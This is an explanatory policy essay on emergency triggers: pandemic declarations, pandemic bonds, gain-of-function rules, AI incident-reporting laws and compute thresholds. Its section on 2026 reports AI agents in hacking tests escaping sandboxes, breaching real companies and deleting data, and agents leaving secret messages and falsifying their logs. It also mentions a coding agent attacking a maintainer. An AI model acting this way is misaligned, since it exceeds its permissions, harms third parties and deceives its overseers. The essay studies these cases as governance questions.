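| COVID-19, 2020 | January 30: WHO declares an emergency, a week after its committee split | 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries | Little for the declaration; world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, partly because of later lockdowns | 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |

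The COVID-19 death toll is a WHO estimate cited in *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024). It includes deaths the pandemic caused indirectly, for example by overloading hospitals.

Ordering a swine flu vaccine in March 1976 was defensible, since even a small chance of a pandemic could justify the cost. By October, when vaccinations began, officials had much better evidence. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, even though the southern hemisphere had been through a winter. But the programme had no procedure for stopping, and it ended only in mid-December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis.

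Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US government in 1978, criticised officials for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and for not planning a time to reconsider. That seems fairer than criticising them because the pandemic never came. If it had come, about 400 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome among 40 million people would have been a small harm by comparison. The decision to start mass vaccination in October, after months without any sign of the virus, was weaker than the decision to make the vaccine.

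In the first reports of H1N1 flu from Mexico City in 2009, 59 of some 850 pneumonia patients had died, or about 7 percent. Most people with mild flu never see a doctor, so this rate greatly overstated how deadly the virus was. Researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide in its first year, a toll comparable to that of ordinary seasonal flu, although more of the dead were young.

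WHO could not have known this in April. A new flu virus was spreading in two countries, and an emergency declaration committed nobody to expensive measures, so the declaration was a good decision.

The more doubtful trigger was a separate six-phase pandemic scale, which WHO raised to its highest phase in June. The phases depended on how far the virus had spread, not how severe it was. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared phase six, so the spread of a fairly mild virus committed them to buying large amounts. France ordered 94 million doses, later cancelled 50 million, and vaccinated about six million people.

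In 2010, journalists reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had received money from companies that made flu drugs. WHO had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, which made the suspicion worse. A review chaired by Fineberg found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO's secrecy and its poor handling of conflicts of interest. An alarm can therefore damage public trust even when the decision behind it was reasonable.

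Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. There was a case for waiting then, because the largest earlier outbreak had involved 425 people and every earlier outbreak had ended without spreading far. By late June the new outbreak had passed that number and reached three countries, and Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, said it was out of control. WHO did not convene its Emergency Committee until August.

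Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO staff had discussed declaring an emergency in June, but worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The worry had some basis, because nearly a quarter of WHO's member states later imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Even so, an outside panel commissioned by WHO called the delay unjustifiable.

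This was a bad decision with a bad outcome, but nobody knows how many deaths it caused. A declaration does not itself send doctors or build clinics, and governments might also have been slow to help after a declaration in June.

When the Emergency Committee met about COVID-19 on January 22 and 23, 2020, it knew of more than 550 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. It also knew that the virus was spreading between people in China and that travellers had carried it abroad. Some members thought it was too early for an alarm they described as "restrictive and binary". A week later, the number of confirmed cases was about 14 times as high, partly because China was testing more people.

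The risks of waiting outweighed the benefits. Another week would bring more evidence, but an outbreak growing that fast would become much harder to contain, and WHO could have withdrawn a declaration if the danger had passed. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

The week's delay in declaring an emergency probably did far less damage than the month that followed. Most governments did little in February, even after the declaration, and many acted only around March 11, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the Regulations. The trigger was slightly late, but the main failure was that the declaration required governments to do so little.

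### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the slow response to Ebola in 2014, the World Bank looked for a way to fund outbreak responses without a long debate. In 2017, it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors earned high interest, more than 11 percent a year on the riskier bonds. If an outbreak met the trigger, they would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would give it to poor countries.

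Investors wanted a trigger that nobody could manipulate or dispute. For Ebola, the main conditions were:

- at least 250 confirmed deaths
- at least 20 confirmed deaths in a second country
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak

The number of cases also had to be growing. Larger payments required more deaths.

Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 and killed 2,287 people over nearly two years, more than nine times the first threshold. But only a handful of infected people crossed into Uganda, too few to cause the 20 deaths that the second condition required, so the bonds paid nothing. The condition was meant to exclude local outbreaks, but in a country about as large as western Europe, it excluded the second-deadliest Ebola outbreak on record. Under this condition, keeping the virus inside Congo also reduced the chance of a payment.

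The same World Bank facility also had a "cash window" that officials could use at their discretion, and it paid about $61 million to fight Ebola in Congo. In this case judgment worked better than a formula, but the cash came from donors. The bonds raised money from investors, who would have charged more for a looser trigger.

The bonds paid out for COVID-19, but late. The virus had killed more than 250 people by the beginning of February and more than 20 in a second country by the end of the month, but the bonds could not pay until 12 weeks had passed and cases in poorer countries were growing fast enough. WHO had counted more than 36,000 deaths by March 31, when the outbreak met the last condition. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on April 17 that it had. The World Bank then divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million each.

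The delay helped protect investors from false alarms, since many outbreaks end within 12 weeks. But money is most useful for containing an outbreak in its first weeks, so each additional condition also reduced how much of the loss a payment could prevent. The World Bank dropped its plan for a second bond issue.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

An outbreak triggers both emergency declarations and pandemic bonds, whereas regulators of laboratory research try to act before one occurs. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people, often to learn how it might evolve or to design vaccines. If such a pathogen escaped, the first incident might itself be a catastrophe. Whether COVID-19 began with such an escape or came from animals is still disputed.

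The US decides whether to fund an experiment based on its predicted danger. Under an earlier rule, a federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The agencies that wanted to fund the research decided which projects to send to the panel.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a much broader halt. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended the others, as the University of Maine told its researchers. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the halt affected 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of these were probably false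 alarms, though nobody has published an assessment of each one.

The order called for a permanent policy by September 2025, but the government did not issue one until July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces rules that relied on lists of pathogens. It bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. First, the experiment aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, or recreating an extinct one. Second, it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

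A less certain danger leads to a lighter response. If an experiment could produce one of the seven outcomes, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Experts need only see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, even if they are not confident it will occur. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Biologists could still reasonably disagree about whether a 1 percent chance is trivial.

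Scientists are the first to assess their own projects, which gives them an incentive to predict that nothing dangerous will happen. To discourage this, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare harmless each year, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

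虎嗅网 quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Sunstein made the same kind of objection to precaution in general. The policy allows faster reviews during a declared emergency, but scientists cannot quickly make up for years of research they never did.

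The ban also leaves gaps. It covers federal money, so a laboratory with only private funding can continue the research. Purely computational work, including designing new pathogens, remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or entity of concern.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance under one part of the policy, and until January 2027 under another. NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspended projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. A temporary halt that began in May 2025 has lasted well over a year for some projects because its end depends on officials finishing the new rules rather than on any finding about the danger.

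NIH is also revising its incident triggers. Under a draft NIH (2026) published in August, laboratories would have to report any infection that a worker may have caught there and any release that could endanger the community. Laboratories in the two highest-security classes would have to report every incident, including possible exposures that made nobody ill. Reports of these near misses could help show how often pathogens escape, which reviewers need to know when they decide whether an experiment is too risky.

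## AI incidents as triggers

NIH's draft would make some laboratories report accidents that hurt nobody, while most AI laws require a report only after a death, an injury or serious damage. That difference mattered in the summer of 2026, when it emerged that AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials said it did not cover the best-known of these breaches.

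### What developers must report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that by November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
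| EU Code of Practice (a voluntary way to comply with Article 55) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases | August 2026 on paper, but the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
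| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 |

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four categories require harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The Code of Practice goes a little further, because its five-day deadline covers stolen model weights without mentioning injury.

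SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

| Event | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes. The law defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
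| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it does not count in a test designed to elicit it |

If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Property damage would not be enough to trigger this duty. Gomez and colleagues say it would, but the wording about property damage comes from the law's whistleblower protections.

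New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. The main difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline, which does not help if an event falls outside the definition. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

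### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether definitions like these would catch the incidents that matter. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in health, finance and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military uses, exclude it?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
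4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident can lead to escalation, an alert, or no international response. Escalation calls for international coordination, while an alert calls for sharing information or offering support. Gomez and colleagues worked through ten incidents, then varied the details to see what would change the result.

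| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
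| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for a sudden, severe event with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage case. Gomez and colleagues used the difficult cases to identify four design patterns that make the EU AI Act and SB 53 miss incidents.

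Both laws mostly wait for confirmed harm, even when the developer can see the danger but not its consequences. If a model helps a user with a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but no way to learn what the user did next. WHO avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring governments to report even a single case.

The laws also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate one image at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, but millions of them together at level 4 or 5. An EU rule, by contrast, requires financial companies to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

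Some thresholds, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, are too vague for a developer to test. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are clear but exclude a wide range of smaller harms. The EU's financial rule has lower and more varied thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a loss of €100,000.

Finally, distinct events trigger both laws, but some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would be in effect permanently, but it might never take effect if it required a distinct event.

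### Triggering on a change in the rate

For these continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution. Banks already monitor fraud this way and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would have to agree on categories of harm and then measure those harms continuously before they could set thresholds.

If the share of ChatGPT users with these risk factors rose from 0.07 to 0.08 percent, that would be about 70,000 more people a week. Chance alone would hardly change a total this large, so even a small rise could be informative. But the figures could rise just as much if OpenAI changed how it detected distress, without any change in its users.

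A rate trigger also risks normalizing the existing level of harm. If the baseline followed recent data, a slow, steady rise could go unnoticed, much as the long Dutch credit boom raised the trend and so narrowed the credit gap. Gomez and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that sustained increases should count as well as sudden ones. A fixed limit would be safer still, but someone would have to decide what number of distressed users is acceptable.

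The study shows ways a definition can fail, but it does not measure how often that happens. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different risks, so five escalations out of ten is not a hit rate. They also did not test the criteria on a large number of harmless events, so the study cannot provide a false-alarm rate. The results for the ten incidents also depend on judgment. On the detailed severity scale, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. They escalated only because the assessors considered the harm as a whole, and the scale has no rule for combining categories.

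### The breaches of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The models had been taking a test of hacking ability without their usual safeguards and had searched for the answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

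The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 24, 2026, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. It reported them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth breach, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic described all four in an assessment of the models' behaviour published in September. In one of them, a model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

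Other disclosures followed. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta disclosed a testing incident in early August. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

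Nobody reported a death or an injury from the OpenAI or Anthropic breaches, and no known damage came near $1 billion. That rules out three of SB 53's four kinds of incident. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

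It is less clear whether the deception clause applies to OpenAI. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, reported in late August that some agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. The clause would still require the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The question is simpler for Anthropic, which found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence.

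It was also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). Without that exemption, regulators could have argued about whether deleted records are serious harm to property, or whether exposed user data infringes a fundamental right.

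The OpenAI breach would probably have met the third criterion in Gomez and colleagues' framework and been escalated immediately, because the company had lost control of its models. An incident trigger could therefore have caught the breach, but California's legislature had chosen a definition that excluded it.

### From disclosure to response

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 is a convenient starting point for measuring how quickly companies and governments reacted.

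| Response | Date | Days after July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops all its hacking tests | July 23 | 2 |
| OpenAI confirms it has deactivated the research model involved | July 28 | 7 |
| California legislators hold a hearing | August 10 | 20 |
| California's governor issues an executive order | September | 42–71 |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | September 29 | 70 |
| A Republican objection blocks a safety-review bill in the Senate | September 29 | 70 |

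The companies reacted first, partly because they could suspend their own work without anyone's permission. Parekh reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. These pauses were voluntary, and the companies could decide when to end them.

For about three weeks, Congress seemed close to acting. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A draft would have let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That is a forecast trigger. Much like European lawmakers after Seveso, the senators were responding to incidents by writing a rule that would apply before the next one.

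*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The next day, a coalition of campaign groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding standards, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, whereas the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws.

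Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Mark Warner's bill was blocked that day, and he promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In the House, the chairman of the responsible committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably not come until 2027.

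The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also signed on September 29, is an agreement between President Trump and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of oversight: controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Under the accord, companies should also ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

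Forecasts had not produced a federal law either. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and that day two members of Congress drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety tests. Five months later, the bill had not come to a vote.

California also had a chance to act before any breach. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, left out both requirements. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach. That may be right, but nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time to prevent the breach. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047,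 have since called for a stronger SB 53.

### Wake-up calls

Many people who work on AI policy expect a serious incident to make strict rules politically possible. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons not to count on this. Safeguards may stop amateurs, so that the first successful attack comes from a determined group and is already enormous. Near misses rarely make headlines, and job losses may build too slowly to cause a shock.

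Even a large shock may not look like an AI problem at first. Investigators could take months to learn that hackers had used AI, and years to trace the origin of a pandemic. By then the public may have lost interest, and legislators may have tightened the rules on computer security or laboratories instead. A scandal over a minor risk could also come first. Politicians who responded to a fake video by regulating fake videos might feel they had dealt with AI and be less open to changing course later. Leicht compares this with the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France strengthened in the 1930s as the German threat grew, and that the German army went around in 1940.

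Others think that shocks do lead to regulation, although not in proportion to their size. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel about which AI shock might lead to regulation. Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo cited the sinking of the Titanic and Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks as earlier examples. He said that timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine can matter more than the size of any one event. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University expected incidents involving children to lead to more regulation, because society has little tolerance for harm to them. Coffee's theory of financial reform, according to which legislators can overcome industry lobbying only while the public is alarmed, also supports the view that shocks lead to regulation.

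The events of 2026 only partly support either side. Breaches that injured nobody made national news and led to a hearing, an investigation by California's attorney general and several draft bills, so Leicht was too pessimistic about the attention such events can attract. The public learned within days that AI had attacked Hugging Face, but only because the victim noticed and OpenAI recognised its own models and came forward, which criminals would have had no reason to do.

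MacDougall's point about combined shocks seems right, because momentum in the Senate peaked after several companies had made disclosures. But the attention did not lead to a federal law that summer. A determined minority in the Senate can block a popular bill, and the president opposed new rules. One summer is also too short to test whether attention leads to legislation, since major bills often take years.

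### How many warnings are usable

In the earlier example, an incident rule beat a forecast rule only if q, the share of catastrophes that follow a usable warning incident, was above 71 percent. Nobody can calculate q for AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe. The 2026 breaches show that models can cause smaller incidents, but not that a catastrophe would follow them or that similar incidents would precede a future catastrophe.

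A warning is usable only if a smaller event comes first, somebody notices it, the authorities learn that AI was involved, and the event meets the trigger. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones have, q is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the forecast rule still does better.

Detecting breaches was a serious problem in 2026. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the first three breaches it found, and about seven months to discover the one from January. The two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Its pre-release tests had shown no sign of such serious misbehaviour. If Anthropic had found the January breach at once, it might have fixed the test environments before April.

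Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs before the attack. If the Hugging Face breach is the harm to be prevented, a warning incident preceded it, but OpenAI's response did not prevent it. This is only one case, and hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

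Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the first to see such signs and have the least incentive to report them. Wei and Heim describe how US aviation reduced this problem. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. A regulator that both collects reports and imposes fines may hear about fewer incidents. The worst cases still require a legal duty to report, because a company can stay silent under a voluntary system.

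Under SB 53, the last step failed for the OpenAI breach even after the breach was widely known. Legislators can therefore raise q by including events that harmed nobody, without making AI more predictable. This would also produce more false alarms, since some of those events would never have led to anything worse.

The value of q probably also differs between dangers. A model that can hack will often attack smaller targets before it could cause a catastrophe, and victims keep records that investigators can examine. A biological attack might come without such warning. In the alleged ricin plot, the authorities stopped the suspects but had not confirmed whether AI had helped them, so the case failed at the first step of Gomez and colleagues' criteria. An incident trigger is therefore a more reasonable main safeguard against AI hacking than against AI-assisted biological weapons.

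## Training compute as a predictor of danger

When a warning incident is unlikely, a law has to rely on predictions of which models are dangerous. Laws on frontier models most commonly base these predictions on training compute, according to Third Way, a US think tank.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute in advance with simple arithmetic. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

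A regulator can check such a figure against the developer's hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. Buying that many chips would cost more than a billion dollars, so a threshold of 10^26 operations exempts universities and most start-ups without anyone having to judge whether their models are dangerous.

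### The thresholds in force

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks |

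The EU threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can rebut the presumption but has to supply the evidence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. Rebuttal can correct a false alarm. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, as AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* notes. This power can prevent a miss, but it is probably harder to use than rebuttal, because officials need evidence about a model whose developer had no duty to notify them. The EPA was in a similar position with chemicals that were already on sale.

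California has no such correction. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. A state department can recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

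The revenue test protects small companies from the heavier duties. It also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet, even though it could train a model as dangerous as any of its competitors'.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump repealed in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a given amount of compute could be much more dangerous in biology than elsewhere.

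### More models above the thresholds

As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, a fixed threshold applies to more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will cross each threshold by the end of 2028. It gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 103 to 306 models for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 for 10^26 FLOP. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before.

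Epoch AI, a research group, separately projected that about 30 models would cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It estimated that the first to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

These forecasts include both true and false alarms. If five of the models above 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, one alarm in nine would be true with 45 models and about one in 30 with 148. But the number of dangerous models might grow too, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

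Whether the extra alarms are false therefore depends on how well society adapts. If hospitals have fixed the security flaws that a 2025 model could find, another model with the same ability adds little danger. But the hundredth model that can help a novice make a biological weapon could be as dangerous as the first if no new defence exists.

The harm from a false alarm also differs between companies. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and argued that the rule could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. This is a fair objection to expensive duties at 10^25 FLOP, but it has less force against a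 short notification or a rule that also has a revenue test.

A regulator can limit the number of alarms by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan for.

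However, a relative threshold can exempt a model that is no safer than before. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP within a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise from 10^26 to 10^27. A new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt, although the rule would have covered it a year earlier. This makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the largest models, but not if it is the spread of a particular ability.

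### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence of the opposite problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

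Four days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, so people have been arguing about where to set a threshold without knowing how much compute the models used. Epoch AI's projection may also be too high, because it extrapolates from outside estimates of compute.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the low compute figures include the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so most of the 2026 Claude models seem to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

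SB 53 probably covers Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's revenue is far above the law's $500 million cutoff. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to report critical incidents apply only to frontier models. If a thief stole the weights of a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP and someone died as a result, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it.

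None of these models is known to have caused a catastrophe, so this is a gap in coverage rather than a miss. Anthropic can also publish safety reports even when the law doesn't require it. The EU's lower threshold covers any of the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, though Kaplan did not say how much compute each one used.

Kaplan said "most", so his statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on training compute, points out in the LessWrong discussion. Nesov considers a case in which the first version of Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and later improvements made training three times as efficient. A new model of the same ability would then need about 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. These numbers are guesses, but if they are close, SB 53 covers Anthropic's most capable models today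 and may not cover equally capable ones a year from now.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, for example by choosing better training data or changing a model's design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, then at that rate the same ability would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

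Two years after the ability first appeared, neither California's threshold nor the EU's would cover a new model with that ability. In the earlier hardware example, a developer could train the model in 58 days with about 1,400 chips instead of 50,000, and many more companies could afford 1,400.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, as the table shows for an ability that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

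| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until the ability needs less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

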